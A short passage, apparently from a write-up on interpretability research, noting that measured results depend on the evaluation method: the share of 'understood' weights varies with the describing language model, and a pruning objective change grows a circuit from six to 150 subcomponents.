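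The choice of test also affects the results. The share of single weights that counted as understood depended heavily on which language model wrote the descriptions. Circuit searches have the same problem. In the princess example, changing only the pruning objective increased the graph from six subcomponents to 150.
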